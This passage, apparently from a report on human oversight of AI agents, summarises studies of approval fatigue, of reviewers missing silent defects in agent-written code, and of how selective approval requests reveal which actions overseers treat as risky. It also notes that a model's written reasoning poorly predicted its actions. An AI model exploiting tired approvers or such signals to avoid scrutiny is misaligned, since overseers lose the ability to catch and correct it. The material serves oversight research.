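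To correct for this, testers would need to know *b*. Mythos 5's run on the real PyPI showed that a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to *b*.

### What repeated requests do to the approver

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. An agent's user is often also its overseer, and has to judge each step while trying to get a job done. The paper connects this with an older finding that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operator has had when it fails.

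They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers can use people's decisions to train later models, so if a tired approver accepts a bad action, a future model may learn that such actions are acceptable.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, likewise argue that constant requests for approval make people approve out of habit, with only superficial consent. They recommend placing requests before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. Of the 63 public documents about agent systems that they reviewed, 40 clearly showed how agents use tools and 37 clearly showed what the systems record, but only 6 clearly showed where a person or policy could intervene. Developers may have controls that they don't describe in public.

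Neither work measured how quickly an approver's attention declines, so the evidence for habituation in agent approvals comes mainly from research on other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts. If approvers do habituate, sparing their attention conflicts with the aim of telling the agent less. Asking about every action wears out the approver, while asking only about risky ones shows the agent which actions its overseers consider risky. For a cooperative agent, asking only about risky actions is clearly better, because there is little to hide from it.

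### Confident reviewers who missed the defect

People can fail to pay attention even when they have few decisions to make and know they are being studied. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail and a comment pointing out the problem. In the last two, it contained a *silent defect*, an error that the checks did not catch. Participants were told in the instructions that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code.

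The participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their supervision would have looked sufficient to an observer, since they had used the agent, run the checks and declared themselves satisfied. Many ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

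Time spent on a task was a better sign of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Successful participants also spent a larger share of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure. Success rose with Python skill, from 17 percent among beginners to 57 percent among advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

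After three tasks, the participants saw how their solutions had performed. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28 to 51 percent, while their average confidence hardly changed. A visible failure may also have made them more careful, though only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

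A payment request that contains only an amount and a recipient is easier to check than a function with a subtle error. But an approver often has seconds instead of the minutes a code reviewer has, and no test fails when a request is wrong. If an occasional visible mistake does keep people alert, a company could mix a few deliberately wrong requests in with the real ones and tell approvers afterwards how they did. The runtime would have to discard each planted request even if the approver accepted it.
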